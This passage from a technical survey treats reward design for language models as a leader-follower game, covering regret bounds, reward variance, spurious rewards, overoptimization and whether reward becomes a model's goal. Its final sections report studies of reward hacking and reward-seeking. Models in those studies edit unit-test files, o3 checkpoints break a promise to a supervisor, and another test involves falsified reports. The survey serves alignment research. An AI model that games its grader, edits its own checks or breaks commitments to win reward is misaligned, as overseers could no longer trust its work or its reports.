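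Lin and Chen calculate how much the leader might lose. If the leader's strategy is fixed, the learner's average behaviour over T rounds is a random response whose expected payoff is at most δ = regret/T below that of the best response. A regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds gives δ = 0.01. With that δ, the leader in the bonus example can guarantee itself 0.63 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.8.

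A leader that changes its strategy over time can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value. In the following game, adapted from Deng and colleagues, each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's.

| Leader's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0.

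Now suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, and the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner settles on Left as Left's total rises to 50 and Middle's falls to −500. After the switch, Left loses its advantage in 50 rounds. Middle's total rises by 1 per round and takes all 500 to return to zero, so the learner plays Right for the last 450. The leader earns 2 in each of those rounds, which averages about 0.9 per round over all 1,000.

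The learner ends with a total of about 0 and has practically no regret, because no single action played throughout would have earned more. But it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Swap regret measures this missed gain because it allows a different replacement for each action. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the leader can't do better than its Stackelberg value in the long run. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner if it has only two actions, or if its payoff and the leader's always add up to the same number.

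Lin and Chen bound the leader's possible gain by an amount proportional to the learner's swap regret divided by T. This bound requires the learner to have no private information. Earlier work they cite found games with private information in which a leader can beat the Stackelberg value even against a learner with no swap regret.

The learner in the example is mean-based, meaning it rarely picks an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Many common algorithms have this property, including multiplicative weights, which raises an action's probability exponentially with its total payoff. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) finds a similar weakness in UCB, an algorithm that favours actions it has rarely tried. UCB responds to its whole history, so a leader can influence its counts and averages before changing strategy.

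Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get the leader within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence of moves against known mean-based learners. This holds even if the leader may randomize in every round. In zero-sum games, by contrast, the leader can respond to the learner's current behaviour, and its total payoff will fall short of the best sequence's by at most the learner's regret bound.

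### What carries over to one training run

The Pinsker bound applies to a neural policy because it holds for whatever probabilities the network produces. But ε is measured against the best response among all policies, so it includes any shortfall due to the network's limited capacity. A margin is still needed, whatever the reason for the follower's errors.

The regret theorems carry over much less well. They concern average payoffs over many rounds, but a designer usually deploys the final policy. A learner that does well for 9,900 rounds and badly in the last 100 can still have low average regret. The guarantees also become weak when there are many actions. Lin and Chen cite algorithms whose regret grows like √(number of actions × number of contexts × T). If each text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 counts as an action, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ actions, and no feasible number of rounds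 T guarantees a small average regret.

If the leader changes the reward partway through training, the earlier rewards can still influence the learner. For a single prompt with exact rewards, natural policy gradient adds η × reward to each answer's score at every update, where η is the step size. This is the multiplicative-weights rule, and early rewards keep their influence because the additions accumulate. A KL penalty with coefficient β makes that influence fade by also multiplying the old scores by 1 − ηβ at each update. With ηβ = 0.01, less than 1% of the early rewards' effect is left after 500 updates. In a large network, early rewards might have more lasting effects, as early training images did on the warm-started classifiers of Vicol and colleagues.

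The same test would apply here, comparing the policy with a fresh copy trained only on the final reward. Repeating it for several values of β would show whether the penalty erases the influence of early rewards at the predicted rate.

The leader's loss from approximate responses is easiest to measure on multiple-choice prompts, where the formula gives the exact best response. Researchers could record ε and the leader's loss in many runs, then divide each loss by the worst case, √(2 × ε × variance / β). Ratios near 1 would mean that training errors tend to hurt the leader as much as they can. If the ratios were near 0, the worst-case bounds would be too pessimistic for real training. For open-ended text, a useful theorem would need a bound on the final policy's shortfall that does not depend on the number of possible answers.

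## How close trained language models come to the best response

The bounds on the leader's loss take the follower's shortfall as given. For a language model, that shortfall depends on how close training gets to the best response in the steps a developer can run. Progress is uneven because rare answers take longest to learn.

### Which answers training reaches first

In the three-answer example, the first policy-gradient step favours B over the best answer, C, because C is so rare. The table shows what happens over more updates, with a KL penalty of weight 0.5 and a step size of 5. The shortfall is how far the penalized objective is below its maximum.

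| Updates | A | B | C | Average reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.264 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.002 |
| Best response | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0 |

After three updates, B is more common than it will be at the optimum, while C is still rare. B's share then falls as C's rises, so a short run is misleading about where a long run would end.

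This calculation uses exact gradients. Real training estimates them from sampled answers, and an answer that doesn't appear in the samples can't be reinforced directly. If a model gives an answer once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 samples will include it only 1.6% of the time.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain slow training by reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs across the answers the policy is likely to give:

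reward variance = average of (r(y) − average reward)², over answers y from the policy

In the example, the reward variance starts at 0.118. With one adjustable score per answer, the squared length of the policy gradient can't exceed this variance, because it weights each answer's squared difference from the mean reward by π(y)², while the variance weights it by π(y). The gradient is therefore small if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the common answers, even if it separates the rare ones well.

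A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small as well. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by 10. The result holds for ordinary models that generate one token at a time, and for both the true reward and the reward used in training.

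The bound does not depend on accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. For any starting policy π₀, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model with which training raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly. They also construct one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but still raises the true reward quickly. With the second model, training time grows only like 1/π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy gives a good enough answer y, so the policy must already give such an answer now and then.

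The three-answer example shows the same effect without a penalty. Suppose the reward model swaps the scores of B and C, so that the answers score 0, 2 and 1. This raises the reward variance to 0.334. With a step size of 10, one update on these scores brings the average true reward to 0.76, while one update on the true rewards brings it to 0.41. By the second update, both runs average about 1. The run on the wrong scores stays there because it has learned to always give B, while the run on the true rewards eventually approaches 2.

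Different starting policies need different reward models, according to another theorem. A reward of 1 for B and 0 for everything else has a variance of 0.082 under the reference policy, while a reward of 1 for C alone has a variance of 0.010. For a model that starts with the probabilities of B and C swapped, the second reward works better for training.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward, and trained five proxies on its judgements, varying the share of comparisons that came from Pythia's own answers. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, then normalized all the rewards to the same scale.

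| Reward | Variance at the start | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

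Training on the accurate reward with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on Pythia's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in true reward, and a measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, and Razin and colleagues point out that the correlation with accuracy is negative partly because they included a reward designed to be accurate but hard to learn from.

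The correlation with variance does not by itself show that the trained model was far from its best response. When the KL penalty is large, the best response gains about variance/β in reward, so a fully trained model would also gain more from a reward with higher variance. The way the results changed during training is better evidence. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward, but with more training the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. If the model had been at its best response, the ranking of the rewards would not have depended on the number of epochs.

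In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the language model. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model. It produced the largest gains in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

The theory assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and the theorems on accuracy and starting policies also assume that the policy is a table with a separate score for each answer. The main experiments ran for only six epochs. Razin and colleagues note that such short runs are common, partly because longer training can lead the policy to exploit errors in the reward.

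### Training on random rewards

A reward decided by coin toss is a useful test because the best response to it is known. Every answer has the same average reward, so with a KL penalty the best response is the reference policy, and without one every policy is a best response. If a model reliably improves under such a reward, the improvement must come from the training procedure and from what the model could already do.

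Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse under random rewards.

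Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

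Shao and colleagues did not settle on a mechanism in the first version of the paper, but their 2026 revision attributes the effect to clipping. GRPO limits how much a token's probability can rise relative to its value when the answer was sampled. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Random updates may therefore favour what the model already tends to write. The steady gain did not appear in runs without clipping, and some of those runs improved or got worse by chance.

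Other researchers dispute this explanation, and some dispute the gains themselves. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably helped Qwen. Part of the apparent gain also came from the prompt format, since Qwen's usual chat template lowered its accuracy before training. Shao and colleagues' own results also support these doubts. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

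Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping bias is too small for the model to learn anything useful from it, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that stronger models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis, treats the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

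*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the learner from the effect of its data. The study used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data. Each checkpoint generated answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. Both checkpoints then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

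| Source of the answers | Learner | Accuracy before | Average change, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more whichever answers it trained on, so differences in the sampled answers can't fully explain its larger gain. Memorized test questions can't fully explain it either, because the problems were synthetic. Runs with random rewards gained 4.5 points on average, but the best gained 66.5, so training this way was unreliable and its results depended largely on chance.

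Mao and colleagues also compared two checkpoints that both scored 3.5%. After training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. Differences in reward variance may explain the gap. A model with a 3.5% chance of solving each problem sometimes succeeds and can learn from the contrast between its successes and failures, while a model that always solves 3.5% of the problems and never solves the rest gets no learning signal from any problem. A leader who knew only the reward and the model's current accuracy could not have predicted the difference.

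### Whether longer runs close the gap

More training should eventually fix slow progress, unless the run settles somewhere other than the optimum. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this for maths problems with a reward for correct answers. They found that accuracy on held-out problems follows a curve that levels off:

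gain after compute c = (ceiling − starting accuracy) / (1 + (m/c)^k)

Here m is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. If k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching half of it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

The ceilings differed between training recipes, although the reward was the same. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A change in the loss function also raised it substantially, while other choices mainly affected how quickly the model reached its ceiling. The runs began from a version of GRPO with no KL penalty, so the best response is to answer every problem correctly. Changing the precision does not change that optimum, so the difference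 in ceilings means that at least one recipe levelled off below it. Because accuracy was measured on held-out problems, some of the gap from perfect accuracy reflects imperfect generalization instead of unfinished optimization.

Fitted ceilings are also uncertain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a curve with a ceiling fit the MATH-500 results only slightly better (R² = 0.982) than a straight line in the logarithm of compute (R² = 0.975). The two fits give very different predictions for much longer runs.

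Accuracy can plateau for reasons other than reaching the optimum. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes one plateau to a schedule that had shrunk the learning rate. Over 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, although the largest change was that the model learned to use the required format. In *PRISM* (2026), many accuracy curves were still rising after hundreds of steps.

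In other cases, more training steps alone achieved little. *BroRL* (2025) started from a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With further training on 16 samples per prompt, the model stagnated and then got worse, but with 512 samples per prompt it improved again. Larger samples may help because they include rare answers more often. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in 40% of batches of 512. *RLVE* (2025) changed the training problems instead. Continuing a saturated run on its old problems for 3,600 GPU-hours added 0.49 points across six benchmarks, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on new, adaptive problems added 3.37.

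Longer training runs therefore close part of the gap between the trained model and the best response, but the rest depends on choices that leader-follower models leave out, such as the number of samples, the learning rate and numerical precision.

### Best-of-N sampling as a near-optimal response

The strongest evidence that language models can produce something close to the best response comes from best-of-N sampling, which does not train the policy. It draws N answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest reward.

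Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compared it with the highest average reward that any policy could achieve at the same KL from the starting model. The policies that reach this limit are the penalized best responses for different values of β. Their expected gain in reward can be written as

gain = covariance, under π₀, of r(y) and exp(r(y)/β) / Z

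This requires only samples from the starting model and their rewards, so researchers can estimate the limit before any training.

A policy's distance below the limit equals its shortfall in the penalized objective for the β whose best response has the same KL. The policy and that best response have the same penalty, so their objectives differ only in average reward. In the three-answer example, the policy after three updates has an average reward of 0.49 at a KL of 0.42, where the limit is 0.55. Best-of-6 sampling produces the three answers with probabilities 0.53, 0.41 and 0.06, for an average reward of 0.53 at a KL of 0.45, where the limit is 0.57.

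Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and safety with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N stayed on or near the limit for N up to 10,000. GRPO and PPO, another common policy-gradient method, stayed well below it at every KL tested, even though the plots show the best runs from an extensive search over settings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a variant called Best-of-Poisson comes even closer in theory, with a KL at most 0.007 above the optimal policy's.

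The estimated limit may be somewhat too low because it came from 10,000 samples per prompt, which usually miss answers that the starting model gives less than once in 10,000 tries. If the true limit is higher, best-of-N would look slightly worse, and the evidence that GRPO and PPO perform poorly would only be stronger. GRPO and PPO may perform poorly partly because training also changes the wording of answers in ways that don't affect the reward, and each such change adds to the KL.

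Best-of-N scores near the optimum, but this is weaker support for the template than it appears. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so in the three-answer example, increasing B's reward from 1 to 1.1 changes nothing, while the best response for β = 0.5 would raise B's probability by 4.5 percentage points. The hypergradient of best-of-N is therefore zero except where two rewards tie, and the leader can't use it to find an improvement. Best-of-N also requires N samples for every answer. A model trained to imitate its choices avoids this, but is again only an approximate learner.

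### When stopping early helps

A designer may not want the best response to a flawed proxy. Suppose the reward model still scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, but C is really worth −1 to the designer. Judges may never have seen C, because it was rare in the starting model's answers. Training goes as in the first table, and the average true reward changes as follows.

| Updates | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
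|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Best response | 0.83 | 0.06 |

The best response is worse for the designer than no training, but stopping after three updates gives five times the original true reward. Training shifts the model toward B first because B is common, and the reward model is right about B. At the best response, an error of 3 in C's reward multiplies C's probability relative to the other answers by exp(3/0.5), or about 400. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive this exponential effect in general. It explains why a smaller β makes reward errors more harmful.

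Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the true reward, and they trained smaller proxies on its judgements. For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward followed

d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gain is highest at d = a/(2b) and falls after that, even as the proxy's score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning took more KL than best-of-N to improve the gold reward, and more KL before the gold reward began to fall. Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL, but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that KL. In that set-up, stopping an unpenalized run early would have worked about as well as the penalty.

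*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) returned to this question with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-N with N up to 8,192. It found that the peak gain in gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only 40%. This curve fit with an R² of 0.992, but a plain logarithm reached 0.990, so the exact form is uncertain, though both curves imply that the peak gain rises slowly with more data.

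Early stopping helps only if the reward model's errors are concentrated in answers that training reaches late. If C really is worth 2, stopping after three updates lowers the average from 0.83 to 0.49. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy need not produce a peak in true reward. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount causes no decline, because it still ranks the answers correctly. Other errors can make the true reward fall from the start, or fall first and then recover.

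The leader therefore chooses the length of training, just as it chooses β, and the right length depends on how the reward is wrong. A designer who picks the checkpoint that scores best on separate human judgements is deliberately choosing an approximate response. Designers of rewards for limited agents likewise judge a reward by the behaviour it produces in a particular learner.

### Measuring the gap

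Whether a trained model has reached its best response can be checked from the model's own probabilities. For each sampled answer y, compute

w(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)

At the best response w(y) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Otherwise its spread gives the distance:

KL(π, π\*) = log(average of w) − average of log w, over answers from π

Multiplying this KL by β gives the shortfall. After three updates in the example, the KL is 0.747 − 0.549 = 0.198, so the shortfall is 0.099, as in the table. At the best response with β = 0.5, log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is 2 higher for B than for A, and 4 higher for C than for A. After three updates the differences are 2.06 and 1.59, so the policy already has about the right balance between A and B, and the gap comes mainly from C, which it has only begun to learn.

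Researchers can miss this if they sample only from the trained policy. If a sample happened to include no C, the estimated KL would be about 0.0005, as if training had finished. Researchers would therefore also need many answers from the starting model, to estimate Z separately as the average of exp(r(y)/β). In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were typically enough, though small values of β required more.

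The decisive experiment would hold the reward and β fixed and measure the KL to the best response at several checkpoints, for several model sizes and numbers of samples per prompt. If the KL kept falling towards zero, the gap would mostly be due to short training. If it levelled off above zero, the cause could be either the optimizer or the limits of the network. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves that, within any restricted set of policies, the one with the highest penalized objective also has the smallest KL to the unrestricted best response. If changing the optimizer, using more samples or using a larger model then lowered that level, it would show which of these had been limiting training.

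## Whether the learner's objective is fixed and equal to the given reward

Measuring how far a policy is from its best response requires a single reward, penalty and reference policy, and the result applies only to the prompts used in training. Assuming that a learner pursues the reward it was given therefore means assuming that training uses one fixed objective, that the trained policy scores well on it, and that the policy aims at it in new situations.

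In the bilevel model, the learner's objective is fixed, because the lower level maximizes a single Jₓ. The model also assumes that the policy scores highly on Jₓ, which real training achieves only in part. It doesn't specify what the policy aims at, since a best response is only a set of action probabilities for the situations that Jₓ covers. Garrido-Merchán's comparison of reward hacking to a badly written contract depends only on the high score. A model that hardcodes the answers to a set of unit tests fits that comparison whether or not anything in its network represents the score.

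### Objectives that change between stages

Developers usually train a language model in stages, each with its own objective. Imitating demonstrations involves no reward, preference learning uses human or AI judgements, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check, such as running unit tests. The research institute Ai2 published one such recipe in November 2025, when it released *Olmo 3* with its code, a technical report and a record that leads back to the training data. The public checkpoints include models from before and after RLVR.

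A two-stage version of the three-answer example shows the effect of changing the objective. Suppose the first stage uses the rewards 0, 1 and 2 with β = 0.5 and reaches its best response, with probabilities 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259. The second stage replaces the reward with an automatic check that gives 1 to A and B and 0 to C. The result depends on the reference policy used in the second stage.

| Penalty in the second stage | A | B | C |
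|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, towards the first stage's policy | 0.549 | 0.406 | 0.045 |
| β = 0.5, towards the original model | 0.908 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| None | any mixture of A and B | | 0 |

In the top row, substituting one best response into the other gives

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂)

Two stages, each solved exactly and in either order, then have the same effect as one stage with a combined reward. If the penalty instead pulls towards the original model, the first stage does not affect the optimum.

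A sequence of bilevel problems captures both of these cases if each stage takes the previous policy as given. It works less well without a penalty, because the first stage then matters only as a starting point. Policy-gradient training would at first raise A faster than B because the first stage left A more common. This case is realistic, since the runs by Khatri and colleagues had no KL penalty.

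A designer who sets the first reward must also anticipate the second stage, which a separate team may control. The objective can also change within a stage, for instance when developers retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers.

### Reward as a training signal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that even a fixed reward need not become the policy's goal. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward, and argues that policy-gradient training generally will not produce one.

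In a policy-gradient update, the reward is a multiplier that sets how strongly the update reinforces an answer. The policy does not receive the reward as an input.

Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If no computation about the button led to the action, the press doesn't strengthen any. The robot may later learn that pressing the button would change its future behaviour, but its decisions still come from computations about rubbish, which give it no reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, since coming to care about the button would make it put away less rubbish.

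Some theorems guarantee that a learner converges to the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that they require far more exploration than a real agent could survive. A person who learned by such an algorithm would have to cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Similarly, training can't reinforce answers that a language model never gives, however highly they would be rewarded.

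Turner also rejects the argument that selecting policies for high reward must produce policies whose objective is reward. Evolution selected animals for genetic fitness, but they did not end up pursuing genetic fitness as such. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object in sight, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

On this view, designers should ask what behaviour training on a given reward will produce, rather than look for a reward that is safe to maximize. This is close to modelling the training procedure instead of its optimum. The five-update learner learned well from the rewards 0, 0 and 2, even though they don't match the designer's values, because they worked as a training signal. De Font Reaulx describes a similar tension in models of natural agents, where a reward must be simple enough to provide updates and must also be what the agent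 tries to achieve.

Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for the robot. Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reward training begins, so they may already contain computations about graders that reward training can strengthen. Turner noted in the essay that the effect of this pretraining still needed analysis. A simple training algorithm also does not limit what a network can learn to compute, so a policy-gradient method could produce a network that itself plans how to get reward.

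### Policies that tie in training

In goal misgeneralization, a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In the standard illustration, a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run rightwards through the level instead. If the coin always lies at the right-hand end during training, running right and seeking the coin earn the same return, so the gradient cannot favour either on the basis of reward. The difference appears only when someone moves the coin.

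Both policies are exact best responses, as were the two parameter settings that agreed on every training prompt, so even a perfect optimizer with unlimited compute would not remove the tie. The designer has to either add levels with the coin in other places or rely on the network and the optimizer to make the intended policy more likely.

A policy that does the task is harder to separate from one that pursues the task's reward, because the second policy's objective always matches the reward. A designer can separate them only by finding cases where the grader makes a mistake. Training on those cases without correcting the grader favours the policy that exploits the mistake. If the designer corrects the grader, the two policies score equally again.

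### The argument from selection

Paul Christiano, whose 2017 method for learning from preferences served as a baseline in several experiments above, disagreed with Turner in a comment on the essay. In his view, once a system understands the world well enough, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour this over time. Limited exploration would protect the intended goal only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition. He also considers humans weak evidence, because much more than reward learning shapes what people want.

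Steve Byrnes replied that an agent could come to want task completion early on, while it still coincides with reward. By the time the agent encounters a conflict between the two, it may understand its situation well enough to avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible if small conflicts are everywhere, as they probably are with human judges.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the frequency of such conflicts. Suppose a policy follows one of two rules, doing the task or pleasing the grader. They lead to different answers on a share e of prompts, where only pleasing the grader earns the reward of 1. Let g be the probability of following the grader-pleasing rule, which starts at g₀ = 0.1% and is the same for every prompt. With a KL penalty, the part of the objective that depends on g is

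e × (g − β × KL(g, g₀))

The penalty compares answers, so switching between two rules adds no penalty on prompts where they give the same answer. The share e of prompts where the rules conflict therefore multiplies both the reward and the penalty, and the learner's best response is the same for any e above zero. With β = 0.1, the best response follows the grader-pleasing rule 96% of the time, even if the rules conflict on only one prompt in a thousand.

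But how long this takes depends on how often conflicts occur. If the log-odds of g are the only parameter and the step size is 10, g reaches 50% after about 1,150 updates when e is 10%, and after about 11,500 when e is 1%. When e is zero, g never changes. In this example, Christiano's argument holds for the optimum, but a short run with few conflicts would end much as Turner expects.

The example leaves out a third possibility, that the model has learned only to edit test files, which also earns the reward in coding tasks but involves no general rule about graders. Turner grants that varied training could favour the general rule, since thoughts about reward would help in every task and each narrow habit in only a few. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, summarizes a similar account, in which a high reward strengthens both a skill and the motivation behind it, and both then spread to similar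 tasks. How far they spread is an empirical question.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained the model to predict the text of thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, that describe a grader's preferences. The documents never show a model acting on those preferences.

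Højmark and colleagues teach one copy of a model that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite, and teach a second copy the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures whose preference influences the model more. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader would give an ambiguous result, because the model might infer that users want whatever the grader wants.

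They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's average influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little.

A more consequential test examined honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

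| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often after learning from the documents that the leadership wanted honesty as it had before, but it almost stopped when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

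Other findings that Højmark and colleagues review suggest that representing the grader can help a model score well, which is the kind of advantage Christiano's argument requires. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered the training reward.

The o3 result comes from a single run, and the growth was less clear on two of the four main coding tests. Training on the documents might also have changed the model in other ways. Following a grader's preference is weaker than being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The model can complete the task with either coding style, and can also complete it by breaking the promise, so neither test offers a choice between reward and a finished task. The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake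 or as a means to something else.

A replication by vigji (2026), *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect when it applied the method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The null result could mean that this training did not make the model follow its grader. The documents may also have been inadequate, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs extensively and warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

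### How learned reward hacking generalizes

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks with a reward that depended only on passing unit tests. Both models had learned to edit the test files. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. A narrow habit of editing tests should not have this effect. These figures are for one style feature on short Python tasks, though most of the other tests showed a change in the same direction.

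The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the habit alone probably doesn't explain the result. The result suggests that learning to exploit one grader can make a model more responsive to graders in general. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already tended to favor the grader, which may have made this easier.

The starting model also mattered in *Investigating reward hacking*, a study by the research group EleutherAI that used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The group found it hard to produce reward hacking in Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning. When it trained models directly on examples of hacking, GPT-OSS models generalized this behavior to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. A bilevel model that includes only the reward and the training prompts could not predict that difference.

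The instructions that accompany a reward can also change how reward hacking generalizes. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the behaviour they expect to reward is acceptable. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which training on overt reward hacking increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. They report that inoculation prompting can partly prevent this by bringing the stated intention closer to the reward, but cite evidence that some undesirable generalization can remain.

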